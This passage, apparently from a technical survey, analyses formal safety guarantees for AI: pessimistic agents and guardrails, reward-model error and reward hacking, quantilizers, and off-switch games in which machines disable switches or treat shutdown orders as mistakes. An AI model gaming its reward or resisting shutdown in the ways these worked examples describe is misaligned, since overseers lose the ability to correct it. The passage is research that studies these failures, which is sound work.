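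Cohen and Hutter apply this to an agent that chooses actions to earn reward. The agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes the top ones until their combined weight reaches a share $\beta$ of the total. It picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A mentor, such as a human expert, chooses the next action instead if the mentor might do much better or if every plan has zero expected reward in its worst case.

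The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a leak from a chemical plant. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until then, $\mu_E$ keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the truth's weight. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that causes $E$ is worthless in the worst case. The structure that made misleading hypotheses dangerous, agreement with the truth until a critical moment, is here what makes the agent safe.

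The designers do not have to describe $E$, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computing limits that define the set of models. The theorem also assumes that this set contains the truth, that the agent's hypotheses about the mentor include the right one, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent must be extremely cautious to benefit from the theorem. With $w = 2^{-100}$ and $c_E = 2^{-20}$, keeping the probability of failure to 1% requires the agent to ignore less than $10^{-38}$ of the posterior weight. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the truth's weight and make these numbers less extreme. The proof treats harmful and harmless novelties alike, so the agent avoids both. The agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and rarely asks for help, but the theorems give no bound on how long this takes.

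Even a very pessimistic agent can behave quite unlike its mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions with a fair coin and one of them gives twice the reward, the agent learns to prefer that one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, therefore dropped the rewards and designed a learner that only imitates a demonstrator. It considers every model of the demonstrator whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the learner takes the first action with probability 50%, takes the second with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining 20%.

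If the true model is in the set, it stays among the leading ones with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The paper proves that, in this case, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result requires a "fair" setting, in which the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. People who behave differently once a machine takes over would violate that condition.

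In a small test, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. The theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking. If $\alpha$ is set in proportion to $w$, this limit grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, whereas the Bayesian loss bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. For the restaurant example, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so the imitator could ask every time without violating the theorem. The bound on unlikely events is also uninformative for that test unless the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, so it is useful for things the demonstrator would never do, but not for ordinary rare accidents. Cohen,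 Hutter and Nanda name realizability and the choice of $\alpha$ as the main weaknesses of their method, and accept that no model will match a real person exactly.

A third proposal leaves the agent as it is and adds a guardrail that blocks risky actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can go wrong, but the most worried member's estimate of the risk is never lower than the right member's. Their guardrail selects leading theories with the same rule as the imitator and blocks an action if any of them puts the risk of harm too high. If the truth has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

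$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{truth}) \le \max_{\text{leading theories } \tau} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

for every action at every time. The proof is immediate, because the truth is one of the leading theories. A simpler bound for independent examples uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. It holds after some number of observations $N$, but the theorem does not give a value for $N$, so a user cannot tell when the protection begins.

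The drawback is again overcaution, since a single far-fetched theory can block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent choosing among ten slot machines that could explode if they paid out too much. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

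The paper also describes a misleading hypothesis that involves no hostile beings. Under one theory, the "harm" signal means that harm has occurred, and under a second, it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative weight stays the same. If the recording ever fails, the data will favour the second theory, which is the wrong one for safety. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be among the leading theories until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but this argument does not cover what happens after an attempt succeeds.

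### A predictor trained without regard to consequences

All these theorems assume the system can compute exact posterior weights. For a rich set of hypotheses, developers would have to train a neural network to approximate those weights, and the network might have faults. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that one such fault, a hidden tendency to steer events towards harm, is very unlikely in a design they call Scientist AI.

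In this design, software first rewrites the training data so that most claims become records of who said what. "The drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer said in 2025 that the drug is safe". The network, $Q$, then learns to approximate $P_n$, the posterior given this fixed dataset. Training must never reward or select a network for its answers' effects on the world. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses $Q$ to estimate how much releasing it would increase the log-odds of a harmful event $H$, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is $\alpha$ or more.

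The paper calls a network dangerous if, according to $P_n$, using it behind this guardrail would increase the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. To bound the chance that training produces such a network, it sorts networks into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when training starts from random parameters, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every step of training,

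$$\Pr[\,Q \text{ is dangerous}\,] \le C R.$$

Within each band, the chance that the network is dangerous is at most $CR$, so the average over the bands is also at most $CR$. The paper acknowledges that this proof is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for thinking that $C$ and $R$ are small.

The paper argues that $R$ should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one network in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper says this figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. But much of the intuition comes from independence, and a network that underestimates the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 errors because of that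 one flaw. The appendix acknowledges that dangerous networks may stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. $R$ would also be difficult to measure, because random networks almost never reach the low losses at which training ends. The paper accepts that experiments could refute a claim that $R$ is small but could not establish it.

The argument for a small $C$ is that training contains no signal favouring dangerous networks, so their share could increase only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does favour. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests one possible link, since it attributes the problem to a network's preference for simple solutions. The design removes the direct incentive to cause harm, which is an advantage over rewarding a system for its effects on people, but the theorem still has to assume that no strong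 accidental link remains.

### Stated and silent conditions

Near the beginning, Bengio and colleagues list the conditions for their safety argument: a limit on $C$, a small $R$, training that ignores consequences, explicit and audited rules for using the network, and a prior and dataset that nobody has designed to cause harm. They also state that the argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents built on top of the network, or several networks interacting, and that they give only a set of requirements for the software that rewrites the data.

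Realizability is one of two further conditions that appear later in the paper, which defends it by allowing hypotheses written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Realizability supports the case for accuracy, but the bound on dangerous networks does not need it, because the bound uses $P_n$ itself to classify networks as dangerous. If $P_n$ wrongly rates a hazard as harmless, a network that makes the same mistake counts as safe. The introduction states this clearly, but the abstract mentions only "residual harm", so someone who reads only the abstract could think that the theorem is about harm in the real world.

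The other condition is that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect copy of $P_n$. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01 and these increases add together, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. According to the paper, developers must check or assume that such accumulation stays within the limit.

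The paper's discussion of hostile hypotheses seems to assume, without saying so, that such a hypothesis correctly describes the malicious agent's effects. The paper argues that if a malicious agent featured in the best explanation of the data, $P_n$ would predict the harm the agent was going to do, and the guardrail would become more cautious. In Christiano's scenario, however, the hypothesis makes false predictions and could assign a low probability of harm to the very answer that would cause it. If that hypothesis had enough weight, the guardrail would allow the answer. The argument about malicious agents does not cover this case, although the paper's general warning about mistakes in $P_n$ does.

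The paper also requires the future to follow the same causal rules as the past. This excludes hypotheses in which the laws of nature change on a certain date, but a fixed rule can still contain a condition that no past case has met. For example, the rule "If anyone opens the valve, nothing happens" fits any record in which the valve stayed shut.

The paper's fallback result, which avoids the assumptions about $C$ and $R$, has a smaller omission. According to this result, the guardrail based on $Q$ approaches the ideal one as $Q$ approaches $P_n$, so the real guardrail becomes adequate if the ideal one is. This can fail if releasing an answer would raise the log-odds by exactly $\alpha$ under $P_n$. The ideal guardrail withholds that answer, but $Q$'s estimate could approach $\alpha$ from below without ever reaching it, in which case the real guardrail always releases the answer. The proof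 must therefore also assume that no relevant answer lies exactly on the threshold.

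## Guarantees about learned reward models

Scientist AI gets no reward for the effects of its answers. Most developers instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model using scores from a reward model trained on human judgements. Theorems about RLHF guarantee that enough judgements will produce a policy nearly as good as the best one. These guarantees mostly exclude answers that the raters rarely or never saw, but a policy trained for high scores tends to find such answers.

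### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assumes that each answer $a$ has a hidden reward $r(a)$, and that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%. The developer chooses the reward model $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, then trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

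$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the policy before this training.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a typical guarantee. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a suitably cautious policy falls short of the best one by at most about

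$$\frac{C\kappa}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the comparisons reveal little about the features that make the best policy good. If rewards can differ by up to $G$ points, $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^G + e^{-G})$. Raising $G$ from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 19 million. When one answer is far better, nearly every rater picks it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

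### Raters, features and coverage

The theorem assumes that a single reward explains every rater's choices. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce this cycle, and if each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. A mistake that all raters share is harder to notice. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, their choices can fit the formula perfectly, and the theorem then guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal by their mistaken standard.

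The true reward must also belong to the assumed class. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, which makes the reward model nonlinear. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for that case, but it has an extra term that doesn't shrink to zero no matter how many comparisons there are.

Coverage is the degree to which the data include the situations that the optimised policy will reach. If coverage is poor, more comparisons may not help. In an example from the same paper, an answer can have a feature that lowers its reward by 1 point, a second feature that raises it by 0.1 points, both or neither. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between an answer with both features and one with only the first, so they provide no information about the first feature's effect. The remaining comparison is between an answer with only the first feature and one with neither, and the rater has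 a 27% chance of picking the worse answer. When this happens, the fitted model treats the first feature as good, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses an answer with that feature and loses at least 1 point. The policy's average loss therefore stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

### Low error and high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that this accuracy is not enough, because the optimised policy produces a different distribution of answers. A model with three possible answers shows how bad the result can be:

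| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is only $0.001 \times 1.1 = 0.0011$, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the fabricated answer. Its regret, the difference between the best policy's true reward and its own, is 1, the largest possible. If fabricated answers were rarer in the data, the average error would be smaller, but the regret would still be 1.

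Low error does imply low regret if the data include every answer often enough. Let $e(a)$ be the error on answer $a$, $\varepsilon$ the average error over the data, and $p$ the share of the rarest answer. The policy picks $\hat a$, whose learned reward is at least as high as that of the best answer $a^*$. Its advantage must therefore come from errors on these two answers:

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le e(a^*) + e(\hat a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

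If all three answers were equally common, an average error of 0.0011 would limit the regret to 0.0033. With the shares in the table, the limit is 1.1, which is too high to exclude anything.

The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it does in Cauchy's theorem on continuous sums. For each data distribution that includes every answer, some level of reward model error is low enough to ensure low regret, but no single level is low enough for all distributions. A language model can produce more than $10^{2000}$ answers, so any data distribution gives some of them a probability below $10^{-2000}$. No achievable error is low enough to make the bound useful in that case. Developers therefore try to keep the policy close to the answers in the data.

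### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed error

The usual way to do this is the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

measured in nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether it works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ the error. The error is heavy-tailed if $\Pr(X > t)$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$.

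Suppose that under the original policy $\Pr(X > t) = t^{-2}$ for $t \ge 1$. The average error is 2, and an error above a million has probability $10^{-12}$. Now let a new policy produce such errors 0.5% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Errors above a million average two million, so the average error rises to about $0.005 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$. The divergence is only

$$0.005\ln\frac{0.005}{10^{-12}} + 0.995\ln 0.995 \approx 0.11 \text{ nats}.$$

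The policy can do even better by hacking the reward less often. If it produces errors above $10^{10}$ one time in a million, the average error doubles to 20,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily high average and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average under such a policy stays close to its average under the original policy.

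Raising the average error in the same way takes more divergence when the error has a light tail. If the error instead had an exponential distribution with an average of 2, a divergence of 0.11 nats could raise the average to only about 3.1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. This result tacitly assumes that an optimal policy exists for every $\beta$. With the exponential error above, none exists once $\beta$ is below 2, because a policy can raise its penalised score without limit through error alone. The result needs tails thinner than every exponential, like those of the normal distribution. They do assume such a tail for the error in a related theorem, where the policy accepts any answer that scores above a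 threshold.

Independence is the more doubtful condition in practice. Suppose the reward model makes normally distributed errors on ordinary answers, whose utility $V$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and no errors on better or worse answers. If those errors vary more than utility does, almost all the answers with very high scores are ordinary ones, so selecting for high scores never raises the average utility far above 1.

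Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by measuring scores from two models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

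This is evidence against catastrophic hacking of those two models, but not a guarantee, because a search cannot cover $10^{2000}$ strings and light-tailed scores do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. Earlier experiments also found that too much optimisation lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains this.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

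A more ambitious guarantee would cover every policy and need no penalty. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot earns 1 point of true reward for each room it cleans out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because any list that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for losing the kitchen.

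The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Cleaning the attic only on heads earns 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. When all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If these frequencies can vary a little in every direction, and the two sets of weights do not point the same way,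 some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. Allowing only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not prevent this, because they too can vary in every direction. But if the list of policies is finite and they do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The impossibility therefore comes from the domain and from a strict definition. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable even if the loss of true reward is tiny or training would never compare the two policies involved. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

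### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), limits optimisation of the proxy reward. It ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things people normally do, by their proxy reward and picks at random from the top share $q$. In the three-answer example with $q = 10\%$, it gives the fabricated answer 1% of the time and the careful one 99%, so its average true reward is 0.99, compared with 0 for full optimisation.

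No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution $D$. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the proxy ignores, the quantilizer $Q_q$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 1\%$, a disaster that people cause once in a million actions happens at most once in 10,000 actions. This bound needs no assumption about which actions are harmful, but the base distribution must already be safe enough.

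The proof also requires every hidden effect to be a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden benefits as well. Suppose that half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 50\%$ always picks a harmful action and loses 100. Carey's version of the theorem allows hidden benefits of up to $c$ but weakens the guarantee by $c(1-q)/q$, which is 100 here. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

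Carey compared quantilizers with full optimisation and imitation in three simulated games. The quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three, but clearly beat imitation in only one. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where they did slightly worse than imitation. Carey points out that the theorem assumes exact access to the base distribution, while the program learned an approximation from recorded play.

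In a long task, the ranking must cover whole sequences of actions. A system that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by $1/q$ at every step. With $q = 10\%$ and ten steps, the total factor can reach ten billion.

### Pessimism and the χ² penalty

Instead of limiting the policy, a developer can use a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The cautious policy in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues rates each option by the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for its worst plausible world model. In the example where one feature lowers the reward, this policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best answer, which has only the good feature, was never compared, but the $n-1$ comparisons show how much that feature is worth. The data therefore have to cover the best policy, but not every bad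 one. The method still needs a class of rewards that contains the true one, and Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be directly usable with a neural network.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get a similar effect by adding a different penalty. They measure how well the data cover a policy by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)]$, assuming the compared answers come from $\pi_0$. In the three-answer example, this is about 2 for a policy that always gives the careful answer and 1,000 for one that always fabricates. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, which is the penalty they add. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match, whereas without pessimism it typically depends on the worst-covered policy. The change takes one line of code in DPO, a common method that trains a policy directly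 on comparisons. The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences, which include cycles.

The χ² penalty is much harsher on rare answers. Moving 0.5% of the probability onto errors above a million, which cost 0.11 nats, gives a χ² divergence of about 25 million. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place both penalties in one family, the Rényi divergences of order $\alpha$:

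$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a P(a)^\alpha Q(a)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At order 2 it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and at infinite order it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(a)/Q(a)$. A quantilizer keeps that ratio to at most $1/q$. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for tails no heavier than $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$, which include some heavy tails. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with token strings chosen to fool the reward model, limiting higher-order divergences kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted one than limiting KL did.

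The new condition excludes the tail $t^{-2}$, which is heavier still. An error with that tail has infinite variance, so even a limit on χ² does not bound its average. A cap on the ratio does bound it, because the average can then be at most the cap times the original average.

The choice of penalty also affects how much more likely a policy can make a rare disaster. A policy with a χ² divergence of 1 can raise an event's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. A quantilizer with $q = 50\%$ has the same divergence but can at most double the event's probability.

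Similar problems arise for robot planners that draw many random plans, score them with a learned reward and favour the best. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tightens an earlier χ² bound and applies it to such a planner. The bound gives a setting for how strongly to favour high scores and a threshold for when not to search at all. The planner can check the setting from the weights it already computes.

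### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Comparing policies one action at a time can miss the combined effect of many small changes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward favours saving money. At each step the controller gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

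Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ under the base policy. Let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward. Then

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. To see why, split the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain on the proxy must come from the true reward.

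If $r = 0.8$ and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations when $\chi^2 = 1$. When $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is $-0.25$, so the new policy could be worse than the one it replaced. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can give such a bound.

The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything that has zero probability under the base policy. The correlation is harder to check, since it involves the unknown true reward. A developer can estimate it from labelled examples of the base policy's behaviour, but a disaster too rare to appear among them won't affect the estimate.

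Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
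| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The evidence for penalising occupancy, meaning the situations a policy reaches, is stronger than the evidence for using χ². In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy had the best result, −10.24. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy, and the gap between KL and χ² is smaller than the variation between training runs. An agent that works over many steps is more like the insulin controller than the chatbot. All these figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method under the true reward, which a real developer would not have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy and optimises policies for the worst case.

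Developers can also improve coverage by collecting comparisons of the optimised policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Each round covers the last policy's answers, but the next policy may produce answers that are not covered. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead chooses which answers to label by considering the worst case over an explicit class of rewards. The analysis behind that choice applies only if the true reward belongs to the class.

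## Guarantees for shutdown and for debate

A learned reward can be wrong about behaviour that no rater saw, so developers also want people to be able to stop a system and to judge its answers. Some theorems show when a machine will let a person switch it off, and others show how a person can judge an answer too complicated to check directly by watching two AI systems debate it. The early proofs assumed that someone knows, or can find, something that a real person or system may not.

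### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, a machine considers an action whose value to a human is $U$. The machine aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows $U$. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

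A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is not negative, so waiting is worth $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ or 0, and the same holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative.

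Suppose $U$ is $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-20$ with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $-2$ on average and stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability $p$, waiting is worth $6(1-p) - 8p = 6 - 14p$. This is negative once $p$ exceeds 3/7, and the machine then does better to switch itself off. If the machine instead assigns probability 0.9 to $+10$, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth $9 - 11p$, so it bypasses the human by disabling the switch once $p$ exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A machine that is certain of $U$ has no reason to wait for a human who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with its own model of human error.

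A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about $U$. A machine with another source could disable the switch, find out $U$ for itself and act only if the action is good. In the first example this is worth 6, more than waiting for any human who makes mistakes.

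### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives counterexamples in which a programming error makes the machine ignore the off switch. In one, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. A sign error has a 10% chance of making the machine calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about $\theta$. It treats an order to shut down as a human mistake and continues.

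When $\theta$ is 1, which happens in 5% of games, the true result is $-50$. These games contribute $-2.5$ points to the average score. No other outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the human's average score is negative with any strategy.

The faulty machine is uncertain about $\theta$ but treats the formula, which contains the error, as certain. The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs allow for the true reward, much as the Bayesian guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses.

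Carey also tried some repairs. Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order restores a positive result, 0.9 on average. But if the machine can take a route where the switch doesn't work, the faulty version does so. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down too, so the human gains nothing. Compensating the machine for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small benefit.

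Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reply that they stated the condition. They warned that a machine with too much confidence in its estimates would be hard to correct and one with too little would be ineffective. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but this guarantee holds only if they made none in the reward or the prior. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends only on one small, verified module. This seems the better target, although the machine that avoids its switch shows that verifying the module alone would not be enough.

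Even a correct model may leave the machine unsure what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the same action is best for two goals, the machine cannot become certain which goal a perfectly rational person has by watching them take that action. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen may want to make tea or to wash up.

Theorems that predict unsafe behavior also exclude cases. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which questions how much this establishes, notes that the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that dislikes tampering,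 which is the kind a developer would try to build.

### When the machine knows more than the person

The original proof also needs the human to know the value of the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the machine knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

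| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is $-1$, and agree on version 2.0, where it is $+2$. The expected payoff is then 1. Under the best plan, the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. A perfectly rational person and a machine with the same goal therefore do better here when the machine sometimes acts without asking.

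Under the repaired theorem, if the machine's observations add nothing relevant to the person's, there is a best plan in which the machine always waits, even if the person does not know everything. This repair is lemma-incorporation because the condition comes from the step in the proof where the person's choice reveals whether the action is good. But the condition excludes the machines that worry people most, which would have more sensors and faster computation than their users.

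Partly meeting the condition may not help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often. Letting the machine send a short message can have the same effect. But if the machine can report everything it has observed, it can always defer.

### Debate and the power of the judge

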